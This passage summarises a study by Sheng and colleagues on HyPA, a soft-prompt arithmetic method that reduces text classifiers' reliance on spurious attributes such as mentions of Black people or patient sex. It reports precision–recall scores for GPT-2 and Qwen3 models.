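Sheng and colleagues sampled the data so that half the comments were toxic and half mentioned Black people. With α = 5, 83% of the comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 17% of the others, so a model can do well in training by treating any mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity. The hardest test uses α = 1/5, which reverses the two percentages and makes this shortcut mostly wrong. The researchers also trained models with α = 1/5 and tested them with α = 5.

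Their method adjusts a soft prompt, a list of 100 trainable vectors placed before the text, and leaves the model's weights fixed. They first train the soft prompt to do the task, then find the change to it that would make the model better at predicting the attribute. Adding a suitable positive or negative multiple of this change to the soft prompt should make the model rely less on the attribute. They choose the multiple using data from the training distribution, so the method needs no examples from the new distribution.

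The ordinary version of this prompt arithmetic trains both parts separately from the same starting point. The new version, HyPA, starts the second part from the finished task prompt and uses a linear approximation of the model there. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve when the test reverses the link. Half of the test examples are positive, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

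| Task (attribute) | Trained with α = 1/5: ordinary → HyPA | Trained with α = 5: ordinary → HyPA |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (mention of Black people) | 0.534 → 0.788 | 0.706 → 0.751 |
| Hate speech (source of the text) | 0.453 → 0.656 | 0.497 → 0.532 |
| Drug abuse in medical notes (institution) | 0.864 → 0.919 | 0.581 → 0.654 |
| Death or discharge from hospital (patient's sex) | 0.413 → 0.443 | 0.451 → 0.509 |
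| Positive product reviews (type of product) | 0.951 → 0.967 | 0.957 → 0.978 |

HyPA scored higher in all ten comparisons. It also had smaller gaps in true and false positive rates between the groups the attribute defines, though Sheng and colleagues show these gaps only in graphs. They leave out SPD because the reversed data have very different base rates in the two groups.

HyPA did no better than guessing on the hospital task, the only one where the attribute is a person's sex. A third version, which uses the linear approximation for both parts, scored slightly higher there, at 0.511 and 0.518. Its scores also changed least as the link varied, though that means little for a model so close to guessing.

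HyPA did not always work by removing the attribute from the model. In the hate speech and drug abuse tasks, the attribute's influence on the answer fell, but a probe could still detect the attribute. In the hospital task, the attribute had less influence and was also harder to detect.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Sheng and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen3, a 2025 model, on the drug abuse and hate speech tasks. HyPA raised the average score by 0.026 and 0.038 in the two smaller models, but made no difference in the largest, which has 8 billion parameters. That model already scored 0.91 with ordinary prompt arithmetic, so HyPA may have had little left to correct. The open models in the hiring tests were larger, with 12 to 27 billion parameters.
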